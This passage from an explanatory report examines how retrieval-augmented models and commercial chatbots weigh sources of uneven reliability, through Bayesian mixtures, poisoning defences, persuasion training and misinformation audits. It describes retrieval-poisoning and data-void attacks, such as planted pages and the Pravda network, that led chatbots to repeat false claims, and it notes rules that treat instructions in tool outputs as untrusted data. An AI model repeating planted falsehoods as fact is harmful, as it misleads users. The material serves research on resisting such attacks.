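| Biographies, honest pages | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, attack on tenth page | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG loses less than a point when there is no attack, so it probably rejects few true claims that most pages support. However, it counts pages rather than origins, so six copies of an invented dam height would outweigh four genuine pages that agree with one another.

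*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the majority without asking the model for separate answers. It turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the page's meaning, and finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the possible combinations of pages. With 20% of the pages poisoned, the system gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time and the right answer 71% of the time. Tan and colleagues also prove a limit on how far poisoned pages can shift the combined embedding. This limit is less useful when the answer is a number, because two pages that differ only in whether the dam is 120 or 180 metres high would have very similar embeddings.

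### Weighting sources by their record

Counting every source equally ignores any information about which ones are more accurate. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each source's vote according to its estimated accuracy. The program estimates accuracy without an answer key, using a method much like the one Dawid and Skene applied to the anaesthetists. It starts from a simple majority vote on 200 test questions.

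If a source is right with probability r, its weight is Nr − 1, where N is the number of possible answers. For a witness who either knows the answer or guesses evenly, r = 1 − ε + ε/N, and the weight works out as

Nr − 1 = (N − 1)(1 − ε)

The weight is therefore proportional to the probability that the source is informative, and a source that always guesses gets zero weight. Of these systems, this one is the closest to the mixture for words. Its weighting only approximates Bayes' rule, but the difference can be small. On yes-or-no questions, it takes five sources that are each right 60% of the time to outvote one that is right 90% of the time, and under Bayes' rule it would take six.

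The more important difference is that the system has no prior. It gives an absurd claim from a trusted site as much weight as a plausible one, so it does not reject outliers.

In one example, two sources dated a television series' return to November 2018 and a third dated it to November 2017. The first two were right less than 30% of the time and the third was right 86% of the time, so the weighted vote correctly chose 2017, while a simple majority vote chose 2018. Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of real speakers from news coverage. Their estimates were 0.18 for a politician whose true score was 0.17 and 0.66 for a social media account whose true score was 0.74. These estimates depend on agreement among sources, so sites that copied one another's mistakes would get high weights.

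Querying ten sources took 6,272 tokens per question, which cost about a tenth of a US cent with GPT-4o mini. Querying 1,000 took 627,115 tokens. Stopping after the four most reliable sources with relevant information cut this to 5,415, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Hwang and colleagues report overall accuracy but neither of the two error rates.

### When to overrule a majority

A majority vote always overrules a lone dissenter, even when the dissenter is right. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, measured how often this happens when GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate. The three models split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those. He and colleagues treat the majority as right on the other 511.

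He and colleagues trained a small classifier, not a language model, to decide when to side with the dissenter. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the dissenter kept bringing new arguments. GPT-4o supplies eight of them by auditing the reasoning. For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-4o read and judge each debate directly.

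| Rule | False dissents accepted | True dissents refused | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 of 511 | 175 of 175 | 0 |
| Classifier | 9 of 511 | 136 of 175 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 94 of 511 | 105 of 175 | −1.4 |

GPT-4o rescued more right answers than the classifier but still did harm. Without the debate as evidence, the odds are 2.9 to 1 against the dissenter. By Bayes' rule, a signal in the dissenter's favour must therefore be at least 2.9 times as common when the dissenter is right as when the dissenter is wrong, or following it will do more harm than good. The ratio was only 2.2 for GPT-4o's verdict and about 13 for the classifier's.

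The classifier's gain is probably a little too high, because He and colleagues chose its threshold for each set of questions using the same answers they scored it on. With one threshold for all the questions, the gain was 1.1 points.

### A combiner for numbers

None of these systems combines figures such as the height of a dam. A program could apply the Gaussian-plus-uniform mixture to such figures as follows.

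1. Ask the model for the height several times without any pages. Take the average as the prior mean m, and set the prior spread τ from the errors of such averages on dams of known height.
2. Show the model one page at a time, and have it copy out the height that the page gives, if any.
3. Put pages with a common origin into one group, and replace each group g with a single figure, x_g, such as the median of its heights.
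4. Give each group a noise probability ε_g and an error variance s_g², which includes an allowance for bias that the group shares.
5. List every way of labelling the groups as informative or noise. For each labelling, multiply together ε_g/W for every noise group, 1 − ε_g for every informative group, and the density of the informative figures.
6. Rescale these products so that they add up to one. Each is then the probability of its labelling.
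7. Report the peaks of the resulting mixture, with the probability of each, and the trust weight of every group.

Each labelling contributes one bell curve, whose variance v and mean μ come from the informative groups only:

1/v = 1/τ² + Σ 1/s_g²

μ = v · (m/τ² + Σ x_g/s_g²)

The program calculates the density in step 5 by adding the informative groups one at a time. Each new figure contributes N(x_g; μ, v + s_g²), with μ and v calculated from the prior and the groups already added. Ten groups have 1,024 labellings, which a computer can work through almost instantly, so nearly all the computation goes into having the model read each page separately.

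The arithmetic is exact, but the inputs are not:

| Input | Where it could come from | How well anyone knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (m, τ) | The model's answers without pages, checked on known cases | Fairly well for familiar subjects, badly for obscure ones |
| Error spread (σ) | Past errors of similar sources | Badly, since few pages state an error |
| Noise probability (ε) | Checked claims, agreement between sites, or a model's ratings | Roughly for large sites, hardly at all for new ones |
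| Noise range (W) | The range of figures a page could print | Well enough, because it has little effect |
| Groups | Shared wording, links, dates and cited sources | Well for exact copies, badly for rewritten ones |

The single-claim experiments suggested that a model's stated confidence would be a poor guide to σ. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Group Perspective Matters* that the probability a model gives to its own text is no better, because it measures fluency rather than correctness. They train a small controller to choose which peers each agent in a debate should read, based on how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are.

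Builders often guess ε. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) assigns a reliability to each type of source by hand and doesn't check these values against any independent measure. In a test with ten questions, its method did worse than ordinary ranking on two.

Grouping sources wrongly can damage the estimate more than a poor guess at ε. Suppose a national register gives a height of 122 metres and three pages with the same invented paragraph give 170. With the settings used earlier (a prior of 120 ± 10 metres, an error spread of 5 metres and ε = 0.1), a program that puts the three pages in one group estimates 121.6 metres. If it misses the copying and puts each page in its own group, it gives a 76% probability to a height of around 166 metres. Grouping three separate surveys by mistake would discard good evidence.

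### Rating documents before answering

A simpler approach is to have the model judge how trustworthy its documents are and then answer as usual. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ConflictScore* as a small addition to their main method. That method splits an answer into single claims, checks each one against every retrieved document, shows the model where the documents disagree, and has it answer again.

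On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, this feedback raised the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, from 82.60% to 85.03%. When the model also rated the documents' trustworthiness before its second answer, accuracy rose to 85.19%. The additional gain is about one more right answer in 600 questions, which is too small to show that the ratings helped.

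Liu and colleagues don't give the two error rates for the ratings, but they give comparable figures for the conflict feedback. Where the feedback identified a conflict, gpt-oss-20b had started with 39 wrong answers and 182 right ones. It corrected 25 of the wrong answers (64%) and changed 7 of the right answers (4%) to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini also changed 4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected only 37% of its wrong answers.

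In one case, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing it was illegal too. Telling a model that its sources disagree doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

Keeping the source of each passage visible has also had small, uneven effects. Huang reports that source labels in a system called Astute RAG raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another, for an overall gain of 0.6.

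These small gains are consistent with the finding of Ashkinaze and colleagues that models judge news sites moderately well but only partly use those judgments. A combiner could make fuller use of them by converting the model's rating into a value of ε and computing the update in ordinary code. The ratings would first need to be checked against sources of known accuracy, since a rating of 0.8 may not mean that 80% of a site's claims are informative.

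The checking isn't cheap either. Comparing claims with documents for 2,293 test items took Liu and colleagues about six hours with Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Training with a known share of noise

In principle, a model could learn the discount without being given the formula. Suppose developers build a training set of dams with known heights and pair each dam with a page that states a height. They make 10% of the stated heights random and give the rest a 5-metre error, without marking which is which. They then train the model to predict the true height, penalising the square of its error.

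Across all the training cases where the model's prior is 120 ± 10 metres and the page gives 160, the true heights follow the two-peaked posterior worked out earlier. The prediction that scores best in training is therefore that posterior's mean, 131 metres. The same holds for every other figure the page might give, so a model with enough data and capacity would learn the whole curve, including the return to the prior.

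The model learns the discount that suits its training set. If half of all pages are noise after release, a page that gives 150 metres should move the estimate by 12 metres, but the model will still move it by almost 22. If developers train on half noise and the real share is 10%, the model will instead discount good corrections too heavily. It can adjust only if its input contains some clue to the noise rate, such as the name of the site, and it learned what that clue means during training.

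A different kind of error causes the same problem. Training on random figures would not prepare the model for a site that measures dams from their foundations. The model would still move almost 16 metres towards that site's figure of 140, because the repair for shared bias needs training examples of shared bias.

### Training to resist and to accept

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on debates between two small models about trivia questions. The debaters produced several alternative replies at each turn, and a program scored each reply by whether its answer was right and how many right answers it led to. Training then favoured the higher-scoring replies, with equal numbers of cases in which the model should hold firm and cases in which it should give way.

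They also trained versions on only one kind of case. The test used new debates, half with a false challenge to a right answer and half with a true correction of a wrong one. The table counts every failure to end on the right answer.

| Model and training | False claims accepted | True corrections refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | 45% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, accept only | 58% | 34% |
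| Llama 3.1 70B, resist only | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, balanced | 20% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, no extra training | 75% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B, resist only | 35% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B, balanced | 47% | 41% |

Mistral's resist-only version accepted fewer than half as many false claims as before, but it refused more than three quarters of true corrections, which is why both columns matter. Llama's resist-only version failed in both columns, perhaps because training led some copies to refuse to answer at all.

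Balanced training reduced Llama's errors on both true and false challenges, so it should help whatever the mix of the two. In Mistral, it reduced errors on false challenges but slightly raised errors on true ones. On these figures, Mistral benefits only if more than about 19% of the challenges it receives are false.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what made a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama change its answer. The probabilities the model gave to the two answers predicted its choice 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. This partly matches the mixture, in which an improbable claim loses influence however confidently it is stated. But the experiment didn't vary the speakers' track records, so it doesn't show whether the model could learn a different ε for each source.

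### Learning from a Bayesian's answers

Developers who know the right likelihood can also calculate the ideal response to each example and train the model to imitate it. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this for flight recommendations. In their task, an assistant sees a user choose among three flights in each of five rounds and must work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. The researchers trained one copy of a model on the recommendations of a Bayesian program and another on the flights the user chose.

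*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two copies of Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on the Bayesian program's answers agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the copy trained on the true outcomes agreed 69% of the time. The untrained model was close to the one in three expected by chance. Both kinds of training should lead to the same behaviour with unlimited data, but the program's answers are probably easier to learn from when data is limited, because they leave out the unpredictable part of each outcome.

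Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated each copy's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. The copy trained on true choices had more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. Giving it the beliefs of the copy trained on Bayesian answers improved its recommendations, but not to that copy's level. Training on Bayesian answers therefore seems to have improved both what the model believed and how well it used those beliefs. The second improvement matters for source reliability because models can often judge how reliable a source is without acting on that judgment.

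The researchers also replaced some of the user's choices with random ones, the closest these experiments come to "no idea" testimony. One random choice made no significant difference to either copy's agreement with the Bayesian program, but three lowered it for both. Agreement with the program doesn't show whether the model recognised the random choices as noise, and it gives neither of the two error rates. To test the mixture, one would train the model on the mixture's posteriors for pages with a known share of noise, then change that share and measure both error rates.

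## What deployed assistants do, and what their makers ask of them

Most people who get a false claim from an AI system get it from a commercial chatbot that searches the web. Outsiders can't control such a chatbot's prior beliefs or which pages it finds, so the evidence comes mainly from audits, in which someone asks chatbots about false claims and counts how often the chatbots repeat them.

### Audits of false claims in the news

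NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has audited the leading chatbots since July 2024. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, each round uses ten false claims from the company's catalogue and three styles of prompt: innocent, worded as if the claim were true, and worded as if by a "malign actor" who wants to spread it. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation even if it adds a caveat.

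In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time a year later. The share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained web search. They debunked the claims in the remaining 51% of cases in 2024 and 65% in 2025, so they repeated more falsehoods but also corrected more. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a real increase but much less than a doubling.

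NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for 11 chatbots in January 2026 at just over 28%. This may not be an improvement, because the rate depends heavily on which ten claims the analysts pick. If the rates for individual claims have a spread of 20 points, the difference between two rounds will have a spread of about 9 points even if the chatbots don't change. Scores for individual chatbots are even less precise. The Decoder, a news site about AI, lists Claude at 10% and Gemini at 16.67% for August 2025, a difference of two prompts out of 30.

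The malign prompts also don't distinguish obedience from belief. A chatbot may write a false story on request even if it gives the story almost no chance of being true. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts on the ground that real users behave this way. That is a good reason to include them in a test of how a product might be misused, but we can learn little from them about how the model weighs evidence.

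A larger limitation is that these audits test only false claims, so they don't measure how many true but surprising reports the same chatbots would reject.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American public broadcaster ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. The test used 15 false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, or by groups aligned with them. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each narrative, then asked six chatbots all 30 questions. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time.

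*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots didn't challenge the false narrative at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15%, meaning that all the relevant links repeated the falsehood. This comparison favors the search engines, because one good link among several bad ones counted as a success even though the reader still had to choose it. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links below them.

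Fact-checkers had already addressed all of these narratives, so the results are probably better than they would be for false claims in general. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of the false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest. A published correction doesn't always help, though. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it wrote about the claims. Google objected to NPR's test on the grounds that such questions are rare in normal use, which is a fair point about how often users will meet these errors but doesn't affect what happens when they do.

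### An implausible story told many times

Outlier rejection should work best on claims that a model has good reason to doubt. NPR's researchers asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in its own capital. Russia had shelled the monastery, and every chatbot rejected the premise. The answers don't show whether the models relied on their prior beliefs or on contrary reports from their searches.

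Assistants have repeated other implausible stories. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) describes a Russian campaign claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had used stolen Western aid to buy a hotel and casino in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht. When NewsGuard tested ten leading models on such stories, several presented them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies data for blocking false claims, so the company benefits if the problem looks serious.

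Suppose a reasoner assigns a 1% probability to the claim that Zelenskyy buys luxury property with aid money. It sets ε at 0.5 for an unfamiliar site and expects one noise source in ten to publish a story of this kind. One story raises the probability to 10%, so the reasoner would rightly remain doubtful. But three stories about different purchases raise it to 93% if the reasoner treats them as independent. The stories aren't copies of one another, so a program that looks for shared wording wouldn't group them. It would need information that one campaign produced them all.

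Blocking known propaganda sites doesn't solve this. According to NewsGuard, a Moscow-based network called Pravda published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda's sites but repeated the same claims from other unreliable sites. Assigning a high ε to one web address therefore helps little, because the same claim can appear at another.

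Some false reports also get a low ε by imitating a respected outlet. Euronews (2025) reports that six chatbots, including Claude, Copilot and Perplexity, stated as fact that the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared his compatriots to a "flock of sheep". The claim came from a fabricated report that imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and used AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed another false story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video imitating the magazine.

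The mixture would lead to the same mistake if ε were set by taking the name at face value. Suppose the Grosu quotation has a prior probability of 5%, and a noise source would print it 20% of the time. The report then raises the probability to 24% if ε is 0.5, as for an unknown site, and to 83% if ε is 0.05, as for an established outlet.

### A pilot who did not exist

In January 2025, Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The Danish military told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor. Sadeghi writes that before the story appeared, the name was associated online only with an obscure nineteenth-century Danish American immigrant. Several chatbots, including Meta's and You.com's, repeated the report as fact.

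Researchers call such a subject a *data void* because little or no reliable material about it exists. As with the vague prior in the dam example, the reasoner has hardly any expectations that the claim could violate. Only the death itself is surprising. The unusual name doesn't count against the report, because an honest reporter and someone making the story up would both give some Danish name, and neither is especially likely to give this one.

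If the death has a prior probability of 1%, ε is 0.2 and one noise source in ten would invent it, the report raises its probability to 29%. A thoughtful human reader might do better by noticing that Danish newspapers hadn't mentioned it. If they would have covered a real death 95% of the time, their silence lowers the probability from 29% to 2%. The mixture described so far can't use this evidence because it updates only on reports that arrive. A program could add it by searching where a true story ought to appear and counting an empty result against the claim.

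The reasoner can infer much less from silence about an obscure product or a newly invented term, since nobody would have written about it anyway. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page about each of 56 subjects with little or no reliable coverage, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Material from the page appeared in 31% of the answers, usually with a link to it. Only 26.8% of the material that the chatbots used or cited came with a warning. These figures imply that about 22% of all answers repeated the page's content without a warning.

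Guerra and colleagues found that sceptical questions reduced the rate slightly, but neither the user's tone nor the choice of chatbot had a large effect. That fits the theory, since a doubtful user gives the model no new information about the subject. If the prior is 50% and a noise source would support the claim half the time, ε has to be 0.8 to keep the posterior at 60%. Such a high value would also make the system nearly ignore honest pages about new products, which often have no other coverage either.

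The size of the void can depend on the language. In January 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in the other languages it tested. Sadeghi reports that other testers found chatbots especially prone to citing Pravda articles in languages such as Gaelic and Finnish, in which reliable coverage is sparse. Searching in several languages can help. Mike Caulfield, a researcher on digital literacy, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish, and said a chatbot had found and summarised the debunking.

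### When another AI wrote the source

In early tests by the *Guardian*, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, nine times in answer to more than a dozen questions. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* lists subjects such as the pay of an Iranian paramilitary force and the life of the historian Richard Evans. Most of these are obscure enough that a model would need to look them up. The model relied on a source that had existed only since October 2025 and so had a very short record to check, though the citations don't show that the claims were false.

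The mixture also assumes that errors in the prior and the report are independent, which may not be true for such pages. An AI-written encyclopedia may repeat a mistake from text that the model reading it was also trained on. If the model's prior for the height of the dam is 120 metres, give or take 10, and an AI-written page also gives 120, the formula with a 5-metre error spread cuts the uncertainty to about 4.5 metres. If both figures came from one wrong web page in the training data, the uncertainty should have stayed at 10.

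The copying can also be circular. Sadeghi reports that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbots' answers to support unfounded stories. A later search could return those articles, and a chatbot would then find its own error, or another chatbot's, under a news organisation's name. Grouping sources by origin would require tracing the claim back through the article to the chatbot. ChatGPT did some of this kind of tracing in NPR's test when it noted that the figures for a supposed petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

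### Obeying a page and believing it

The makers' most precise rules about outside text cover the commands in it rather than the truth of its claims. OpenAI's first *Model Spec*, as thezvi quotes it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, assumed that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contain "untrusted data". The rule applies that phrase to instructions in the text, so it doesn't amount to a noise probability ε close to 1 for the text's claims. A model that gave every search result an ε of 1 would have no reason to search.

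OpenAI's wording on belief is much looser. When NPR asked about its results, the company cited the latest *Model Spec*, under which the assistant should focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". That instruction relies on the model to recognise a reliable source and act on that judgment, which the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested did only in part. Microsoft told NPR that its AI answers are grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Grounding makes an answer match the search results, so it gives no protection when those results are false.

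OpenAI's Model Spec is more specific about uncertainty. Its October 2025 version ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This corrects the grading that Kalai and colleagues blame for bluffing, but a model also needs point values to decide when to hedge. If the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −2 points, the model should decline when its best answer has less than a 42% chance of being right, hedge between 42% and 83%, and answer plainly above that. Other point values would change these thresholds. In the earlier example of a page that gave 160 metres, the peak at 120 held 65% of the probability, so under this scoring the model should answer 120 metres with a hedge.

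OpenAI also doesn't want the facts in an answer to depend on how the user phrases the question, and asks the assistant not to change its position just to agree with the user. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to tell people things they may not want to hear. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has, even when that means disagreeing with an official body, so in the mixture every institution would have an ε above zero.

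### How close the rules come to graded trust

Anthropic comes closest to asking for a noise probability. It tells Claude to trust an established programming tool more than a poor website, to trust any channel of information less the more easily someone could tamper with it, and never to assume that a channel is completely secure. Claude can judge how easy tampering would be before reading the message, just as the reasoner sets ε before reading it. Claude is meant to trust the programming tool only until there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, so the content of a report can lower Claude's trust in its source, as it can lower the trust weight w.

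Anthropic likewise wants Claude to extend reasonable good faith to other AI agents, including copies of itself, while staying somewhat guarded and revising its view of them as it sees how they behave. This resembles learning ε from a source's record. But the advice is mostly about agents that might act badly, and Claude would have no reason to suspect an honest copy that shares its mistakes.

Neither company attaches numbers to any of this, and there are good reasons not to. A fixed ε for each website would soon be out of date and would not distinguish a newspaper's reporting from a video that imitates it. But without numbers, nobody can check from the rules alone whether a model discounts a source by the right amount, since "appropriate" scepticism could mean moving the estimate for the dam by 1 metre or by 20.

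The rules also describe what the makers want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. To measure the gap, OpenAI writes short test conversations, each aimed at one clause, with a rubric that helps a grading model decide whether the answer complies. This works for a rule such as "answer only in haiku". Testing for graded trust would require comparing answers across sources, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did, because you can't tell from a single answer whether the model would have changed its answer less for a less reliable source.
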